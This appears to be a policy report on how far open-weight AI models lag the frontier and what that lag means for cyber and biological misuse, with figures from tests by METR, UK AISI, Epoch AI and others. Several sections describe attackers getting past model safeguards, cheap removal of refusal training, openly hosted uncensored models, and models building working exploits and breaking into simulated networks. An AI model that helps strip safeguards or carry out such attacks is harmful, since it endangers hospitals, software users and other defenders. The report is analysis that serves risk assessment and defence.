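Closed developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. To find out how much difference this makes, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

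METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup.

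The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

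The "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

The figure of 1.4 is the most useful for estimating the lag, since an open-weight model has to match the best closed model from any developer. If the frontier moves 1.4 times as fast as before and open-weight developers keep to the old pace, they need 1.4 years to cover what the leaders cover in one, so the lag grows by almost five months a year. At Anthropic's 1.9, it would grow by almost eleven months a year.

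Open-weight developers won't keep to the old pace, though, because they can automate their research too. A laboratory that did everything the leader did, four months later, would stay four months behind, but the gap in scores would widen because faster progress would add more points in four months. To keep the lag constant, the follower needs enough processors to run as many automated researchers as the leader. Epoch AI therefore thinks automation could widen the capability gap even if the computing gap stays the same. A shortage of processors would then hold back Chinese laboratories in both research and training.

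Published lags may be slow to show any of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration is hard to see in Anthropic's public models and becomes clear only with the unreleased ones. Open-weight models could stay three months behind the best models on sale while falling further behind the best unreleased ones.

### What helps followers

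Methods developed at one laboratory spread to others. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with much less computing power. Epoch AI describes another case, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information about how it worked. Knowing that something is possible helps a lot, because a laboratory can commit its staff and processors to one approach instead of testing many.

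But even when a method is public, the training run that uses it might last three months. The leaders can also read what the followers publish, and open-weight developers publish more. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so future followers may have less to copy.

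Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but this probably favours the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American companies pay about twice as much even after adjustment for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

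More efficient training shortens the follower's lag, even though the leaders use the same improvements. The follower's share of the leader's effective computing power stays roughly the same, but both grow faster, so the follower reaches the leader's current level sooner. If hardware grows fourfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's power is 13 months behind when efficiency doubles each year, and less than nine months behind when it improves sixfold. Rapid progress in efficiency is a large part of why a tenfold difference in computing power amounts to a lag of months instead of years.

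Chinese chips are improving too, though not relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found China's hardware closing the gap on paper, but Epoch AI expected developers to prefer Western chips for years because the software for Chinese ones was unstable and poorly documented. In a later analysis of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expects the hardware gap to widen, with Nvidia's best chip going from about seven times as powerful as Huawei's in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027.

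Huawei's chips are more competitive at running models than at training them. Assuming a price of about $20,000, the Ascend 950DT can do less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but it offers just as much memory speed per dollar. Memory speed matters most when a model generates its answers, so a lab could serve customers on Ascend chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some.

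The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If those processors were as fast as Huawei's average chip of 2026, the cluster had about 14 times the computing power that DeepSeek used for V3, but only a fortieth of Colossus 2's.

American companies that release open weights have no such problem. Amazon can buy or make as many processors as it needs. Its Ergo model is behind because Amazon started recently and chose not to spend more. On 3 December, Raschka put Ergo about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American company could close that gap without any change in export policy if it wanted to pay for a stronger model and give it away.

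### A forecast that came due

In June 2026 the founder of the AI company Doubleword published *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). Dborin measured how far open-weight models lagged the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December.

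On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. That count uses the Progress Index, while the forecast used a different index, so it isn't a strict test of the forecast. But the forecast almost certainly failed on its own index too, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the leading open-weight model in December, had launched three points behind the closed leader on that index.

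Dborin did not take the date very seriously. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate tests from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The actual lag on 3 December was about three months, so the flat forecast was about two months too high, while the trend line, which predicted no lag, was three months too low. The flat forecast is closer to the average lag over a full release cycle, which was about four months for Moonshot's models in late 2026.

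The results of the 18 tests also explain why the line was misleading. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. Open-weight developers had caught up in the skill that they and their customers cared about most. By June there was hardly any coding lag left to remove, so that gain could not be repeated.

If the catch-up times that Cloutier and colleagues measured kept halving, open-weight developers would match the next new kind of model in two or three months. But closed developers are also releasing models faster. On average, they released a new model every 120 days in the reasoning period, and OpenAI and Anthropic released one every 51 days in the agent period. An open-weight developer that took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning period was about two releases behind by then, while one that took five or six months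 in the agent period was three or four behind.

A forecaster could just as easily find a widening trend. The latest lag Epoch AI lists, from October 2026, is six to seven months. That is longer than its earlier averages, but it covers only hacking. None of these series is long or consistent enough to extrapolate, so the causes of the gap are a better guide than the trend lines.

### Three scenarios

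The lag will probably stay near its present level for most of 2027. Most models released in the next few months will be trained on processors that laboratories already have, so the November rule can't have its full effect at once. In this scenario, the best open-weight model would be two to four months behind the frontier on release day, a new one would take the lead among open-weight models every three or four months, and the average lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index would remain between four and six months. Chinese laboratories would go on renting or smuggling enough Nvidia chips to keep their share of computing roughly constant.

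After that, the gap is more likely to widen than close, because export controls, revenue and research automation all favour the closed developers. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing, and Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Suppose Chinese hardware grows 2.6-fold a year while the leaders' grows fourfold, and research automation speeds up only the leaders, by a factor of 1.4. The lag would then grow by about seven months a year, and open-weight developers would need about a year to match the closed models of late 2027. This case is pessimistic because it assumes that followers gain nothing from automation.

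The first signs of widening would probably appear on long, private tests. Two leading open-weight releases in a row that were more than four months behind the frontier on release day would be stronger evidence, because one could just be a disappointing model. Another sign might be Chinese laboratories turning away customers for lack of processors, as Moonshot did in July, or postponing larger models. A second assessment like METR's could show whether Anthropic's unreleased models were still speeding up.

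Closing the gap would take a much bigger change. With r at 24, the followers' current six-month lag implies that they have about a fifth of the leader's effective power, and they would need about three-quarters to cut the lag to one month. Large legal chip sales could provide part of the difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200 processors would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's whole output for 2026.

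The gap could close faster if a company with frontier-scale computing published its best model, or if closed developers slowed down by law or by choice. Early signs of this would be export licences for hundreds of thousands of chips, or an American open-weight model released within two months of the closed model it matched. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese processors would show that export controls were losing their effect. An open-weight model would have caught up if it led on private tests and long tasks as well as on an index, but first place on a single index would be weak evidence.

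## How much time does the gap give for safety work?

A lag of several months gives defenders, such as software companies and hospital IT departments, time to prepare for a dangerous capability after it appears in a closed model and before anyone can download it. That period is the safety lead time. The lag also lets the developer of the leading closed model slow down for a while, for example to test a new model for longer, and still be ahead of its followers. The best measurements of the time available come from tests of how well models can hack.

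### The British tests

The fullest comparison is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tests of single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require someone with at least ten years in the field.

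The institute also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | On the 70 narrow tasks | On the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
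| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The lag had been six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which supports the four-month figure.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the long attack and then got stuck. The test can't show whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. UK AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because the institute has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. A skilled human attacker can do the planning and use the model only for single steps, so four months is the safer assumption when defending against such people.

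The capability was also much cheaper by the time it reached open-weight models. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

### Why Epoch AI found a longer lag

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Alexander Barry, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's capability index for hacking. This gap agrees with UK AISI's result for long attacks but is longer than the four months UK AISI found for narrow tasks.

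The two organisations tested different models at different times, and the frontier had moved unusually far in between. UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from February and earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. GLM-5.3 could be far better than GLM-5.2 but still fall just short of the April models, and so match only a closed model from February or March. Its lag would then be longer despite its progress.

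The date we count back from also matters. Counting back six to seven months from 28 August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, gives February. Counting back from 16 October, when Epoch AI published its finding, gives mid-March to mid-April, around the time of Mythos Preview. The two dates are seven weeks apart, which is more than half the difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag.

An index that combines several tests can also give a different result from either of UK AISI's tests alone. A planning figure of four to seven months covers both organisations' results.

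### When did Mythos-level hacking become downloadable?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. A lag of four to seven months pointed to an open-weight equivalent between 7 August and 7 November. Three models were candidates:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Time after Mythos Preview | Had it reached that level? |
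|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 3.6 months | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 4.7 months | Roughly, at building attacks on software |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 November | 7.0 months | Very probably, at long attacks on networks |

Kimi K3 was clearly too weak to match Mythos Preview. CAISI found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview had scored 57%. By then the top American models had improved further, averaging 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

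GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, almost level with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in September that open models with Mythos-like abilities "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Nathan Lambert, who is much less worried about open weights, also thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). The model was less impressive at long attacks. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind the leading models.

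Kimi K3.1 Pro made up much of that difference. UK AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, two months after Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* shows that Mythos 5 nearly completes the older 32-step attack. Constantin reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing Kimi's weights, but the model evidently still had a great deal of hacking skill.

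So the forecast was right, with software attacks arriving near the start of the period and network attacks at the very end. The test was fairly easy because the period was three months long. It is more impressive that the lag held across the April jump, since UK AISI had warned in July that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

### Adaptation buffers

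In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its spread. She points out that training a model to any fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, even though training the best models gets more expensive. If a certain level is enough to help a novice attack a power grid, more and more people will be able to afford a model that reaches it. To stop them all, a government would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, with less and less success. Toner therefore recommends delaying the spread for a limited time and using that time to make society harder to attack.

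The buffer can begin before a model is announced:

adaptation buffer = date the capability becomes freely available − date defenders can clearly foresee it

If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, a warning at that point would have given defenders about 50 extra days. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can postpone open releases so that it ends later, or forecast dangerous abilities sooner so that it starts earlier. One way to forecast them is to run trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological work.

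The end date also depends on the attacker's hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs several data-centre processors. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match a frontier model within a year of its release. If this still holds for hacking, people will be able to run something like Mythos Preview on a good home computer by about April 2027.

Much of the work Toner suggests doesn't require AI. Governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building factories that can switch quickly to making a new vaccine. Most of these would take far longer than seven months, so for biological weapons an early forecast is more useful than a short delay in releasing weights.

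Toner doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. The argument also covers only misuse by people. Toner is much less confident that gradual adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### How defenders used the Mythos buffer

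Fasano and colleagues report that the security teams with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak. But after a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix, send it out and get people to install it.

Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in their code before users receive it, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI tested how risky this delay is by giving GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to do this for each new version of the Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It succeeded with all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. For each version, it built a web page that would have let the attacker read files on the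 computer of anyone who visited the page with that version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on them.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose developers publish fixes at random times, and every fix goes out with the next update. An attacker who needs two days would be ready before the update for five-sevenths, or 71%, of the fixes. One who needs 12 hours would be ready for 93%. With daily updates, the first attacker would always be too late, and the second would be in time for half of the fixes. These figures leave out testing, which often delays a fix further, and people who put off installing updates. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to go out.

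Browser makers are among the fastest organisations at this. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Many organisations were still working through the new flaws when the buffer ended. Lambert describes a wave of critical disclosures in late October, known as "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were strained. Lambert sees this as a sign that the system was working, but expects discovered vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before levelling off.

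UK AISI's December tests give some idea of how much hardening helps. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports these results:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic protection, including antivirus on every machine; attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Patched machines and restricted accounts; attacker starts outside, with one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
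| Well secured, with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Based on a small number of attempts, thorough security seems to be enough, but the recommended basics do not. On the first network, an attacker who could keep trying would need three or four attempts on average to succeed, and each successful run cost Kimi's user about $42. A real company might notice the failed attempts, but nobody was watching the simulated companies, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

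Thorough security may not be enough for long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the third network in every completed run, though a set-up error had given them extra access at the start. GPT-6 Astra was already available when Kimi K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October, so if the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should reach GPT-6 Astra's level by late May 2027.

### Who gets the early access?

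A buffer helps only the defenders who can use it. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that makers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few partners of closed-model companies. A small team outside Glasswing could install the project's fixes, but it couldn't use Mythos Preview to check its own code. By the time it could run a comparable model itself, attackers could too, because both got access on the same day.

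This is a good argument for wider early access, but a weaker one for publishing the weights sooner, because closed developers can admit more teams and still refuse or ban others. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their most capable hacking models. Z.ai gave partners early access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but their two-week head start was barely long enough for two rounds of browser updates.

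Lambert doubts that the buffer was essential. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no collapse. He based this on the limited public evidence of harm in the month after GLM-5.3's release. The comparison is unfair because defenders had by then spent almost five months finding and fixing flaws with Mythos-level help. After Black October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word.

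### A developer that waits

In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Among other things, it would make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to give time to find out whether the model is trustworthy before it shapes its successor. Amodei had complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, about how slowly governments react.

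The wait would delay the next model by less than 60 to 90 days, because the developer's staff would keep working with the older model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days costs:

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model would multiply the speed by 1.4 (s = 1.4), the delay is 17 to 26 days. If it would double the speed, the delay is 30 to 45 days. The more powerful the new model, the closer the delay comes to the full wait. The table subtracts a 90-day wait from three measured lags and assumes that the follower carries on as before.

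| Measured lag | Lead before the wait | Lead left if s = 2 | Lead left if all work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind Claude Fable 5.1, on release day | 64 days | 19 days | None; the follower is 26 days ahead |
| GLM-5.2 on narrow hacking tasks | 4 months (122 days) | 77 days | 32 days |
| GLM-5.2 on the long attack | 7 months (213 days) | 168 days | 123 days |

One wait therefore fits within every measured lag, as long as research continues. Repeated waits are harder to fit. At 45 days per generation, they would use up a 122-day lead after three generations.

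These lags only roughly measure the time available for safety work. The wait applies to a company's internal models, often before their release, and a developer's lead is longer inside the company than in public. A lead in hacking or on a general index may also differ from a lead in the ability to do AI research, which determines how fast a follower could pull ahead.

### Do open-weight followers make slowing down pointless?

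If the leading developers delayed for longer than their lead, a follower would have the most capable model. That follower might publish its weights, spend less on safety and be unable to recall a dangerous release. On this view, delaying for longer than the lead makes the world less safe, so a smaller lead gives developers less time to slow down.

For any single American developer, though, closed competitors limit the time for safety work more than open-weight ones do. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model about every 51 days in the period Cloutier and colleagues studied. If one of them waited alone, it could lose its lead to the other long before Moonshot caught up. Amodei's proposal addresses this by binding every frontier developer in the United States, but American law can't require Moonshot to wait.

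Followers may still slow down when the leaders do, because they rely partly on the leaders' outputs and ideas. If half of a follower's progress depended on new frontier work (a made-up figure), a 45-day delay by the leaders would reduce their lead by only about 23 days. A follower that caught up would lose this help.

It would also need the hardware. Pukar Hamal, founder of SecurityPal AI, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the best chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. His point about chips is well supported, but the one about data is less convincing given how close Kimi K3.1 Pro has come to the frontier. Toner points out that chip controls can't keep a fixed capability from spreading, but they can limit who builds the enormous clusters needed at the frontier. The controls are therefore better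 at protecting a developer's lead than at giving organizations such as hospitals time to prepare for a capability's spread.

Chinese developers might also become more cautious as they neared the frontier. If closed developers slowed down, DeepSeek's models would catch up sooner, and the strictest tier of the company's release policy would then apply to them. But DeepSeek can change that policy, so the US government could hardly rely on it when deciding how long American developers should wait.

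The strongest reply is that a lead helps safety only if somebody uses it for safety work. A developer that always stays four months ahead and never slows down gains sales but no extra time to check its models. Nobody knows whether 60 to 90 days would be enough to find a serious problem, and a developer that found one might need much longer to fix it.

Developers and defenders can use the same months. The new model already exists during the wait, so its developer could let defenders use it to look for flaws. Ninety days of such access would be more than six times as long as Z.ai gave its partners. But if the wait lets followers get closer, defenders will have less time before the next dangerous capability becomes downloadable.

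## What happens when a dangerous capability becomes freely available?

If defenders aren't ready when a dangerous capability becomes downloadable, attackers can use it freely against weak defences for a period called the misuse window. Its length depends on how long defenders need to adapt and how long open-weight developers take to catch up with the frontier.

### The misuse window

Suppose defenders need A months, counting from the day the capability first appears in a closed model, and an open-weight model has it after L months. Then:

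misuse window = A − L, or zero if L is longer than A

If defenders need 12 months, a four-month lag leaves them exposed for eight months after the open-weight model arrives, and a seven-month lag leaves them exposed for five. If they need only three months, they finish before the model arrives in both cases. The table uses the lags measured for hacking and adds a hypothetical defence that takes five years.

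| Time defenders need (A) | Window if L = 4 | Window if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 60 months | 56 months | 53 months |

Three extra months of lag shorten the window by more than a third in the second row, but by only 5% in the third. Delaying a release therefore helps most when defenders are nearly ready. If a defence takes years, speeding it up or keeping the capability out of open-weight models altogether is more useful.

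A also varies between defenders. Browser makers send out fixes every week, while a hospital with old equipment may take years to patch it. In April 2026, Chmura expected more attacks on known flaws that organisations had not yet patched. The window stays open for those organisations even though a fix exists.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out misuse before an open-weight model arrives, but people misuse closed models too. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security group, collected logs from attackers' computers running tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that most of these attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated tricks. Skilled attackers achieved far more than novices.

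Misuse can also keep growing after a model's weights are released, because running costs fall. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of the closed models it rivalled. In tests by UK AISI, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro gets less far in each attack, but $1,000 would pay for about 840 of them, compared with about 12 using Opus 4.6.

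Some defences may never catch up, in which case the window never closes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open-weight image models let people with little skill make such pictures on a phone or laptop, so it is no longer feasible to stop the models from spreading. Websites can remove the pictures and governments can punish the people who make them, but private and encrypted channels limit how much this helps.

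The formula also measures the length of the window, not the damage done during it. A one-month window for a pandemic virus could be far worse than a ten-year window for better scam emails.

### Protections that end with the release

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, ban accounts, fix its filters when someone gets around them, and withdraw the model. UK AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Some monitoring may still be possible for very large models, because most people rent them from hosting providers. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these hosts to detect misuse, but this wouldn't cover copies that people run privately.

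A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove that training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research that likens its effect to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their usual protections. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that removing the refusals altogether cost about $1,200.

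Many attackers wouldn't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. In October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but similar models remained. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says it only makes a model answer questions and doesn't make the user malicious. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks mass distribution makes matters worse.

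### Why biology is different from hacking

Software companies can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should therefore focus on improving security, because keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". In the formula, this means reducing A instead of trying to increase L.

That advice is much less reassuring for biology, where vaccines and other defences can take years. But a biological attacker also needs materials and laboratory skills that can't be downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models gave people little more access to the necessary information than the internet did. They add that information may not be the main barrier. Both studies, however, predate models that reason at length. By mid-2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude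 Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" risk in biology, a level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Both decisions were precautions and didn't prove that the models could do this.

ChatGPT Agent came out in July 2025. If open-weight models lag behind closed models in biology by as much as they do in hacking, they reached its level between November 2025 and February 2026. This is only a guess, because the two lags may differ.

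### OpenAI's worst-case study

Most developers test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do with the weights. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model until it almost never refused, without making it less capable. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

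The biology version scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on every internal test except one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. The biology version did better than human experts on written questions about biological threats but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1.

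The hacking version hardly improved. No version completed any simulated network attack without hints, and the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. The models failed mostly because they managed time and tools badly, which extra hacking practice didn't fix. These results no longer reflect what open-weight models can do. By December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro could take over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts.

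OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model was below the High capability threshold in both fields, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The study may have underestimated the danger, because most of its tests were harmless substitutes for real tasks and the researchers didn't restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. It probably also exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, since those models didn't get the same extra training.

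Wallace and colleagues warn that small improvements can add up. If each new open-weight model scored 3 points higher than the last on a biology test, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but ten releases would raise the score by 30 points.

Later public assessments of biological risk have been less thorough. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the finding shows how readily the model answers rather than how capable it is. The non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks.

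Neither assessment shows how much GLM-5.2 would help a novice in a real laboratory. OpenAI published a worst-case study of gpt-oss, but nobody appears to have published one for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are much stronger models. Their biological risk is therefore far less certain than their hacking ability.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts, so that removing its refusals would reveal little. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with several 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version used a small AI model to keep some of the harmless documents among these.

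The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, but on one form of the biology test they did no better than chance. The researchers then trained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, as an attacker might. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, while earlier protections had failed within a few hundred.

This attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost under $100 at $2 per processor-hour. Computing is therefore not a major obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues accept. They think the hard part is finding good training material. Experts had spent over $200,000 creating the collection of papers and test questions used in the study, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

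Filtering has a serious weakness, though, because the model can still use the missing information if a user gives it a document that contains it. A model with web search could find some of these documents itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a document can also read it without the model's help. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a model may explain a paper that a novice couldn't understand. An attack that combined further training with supplied documents defeated every defence the researchers tried.

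The study also used small models and multiple-choice questions, so its results may not hold for a model like Kimi. OpenAI had less success when it cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data had no such cut. One likely reason is that the remaining half was enough to learn from.

Filtering probably works better for specific facts than for broad skills. A model can learn a good deal about breaking software by learning to write and repair it, and developers don't want to remove that ability. Moonshot nevertheless removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports these results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

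| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. An attacker might also restore some of the missing skill with further training, since hacking guides are easier to find than instructions for biological weapons.

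Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do, a more modest goal than making the model harmless. On this test it succeeded. Kimi would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, which anyone could already download, but the cuts brought its score below that model's.

### Misuse on record

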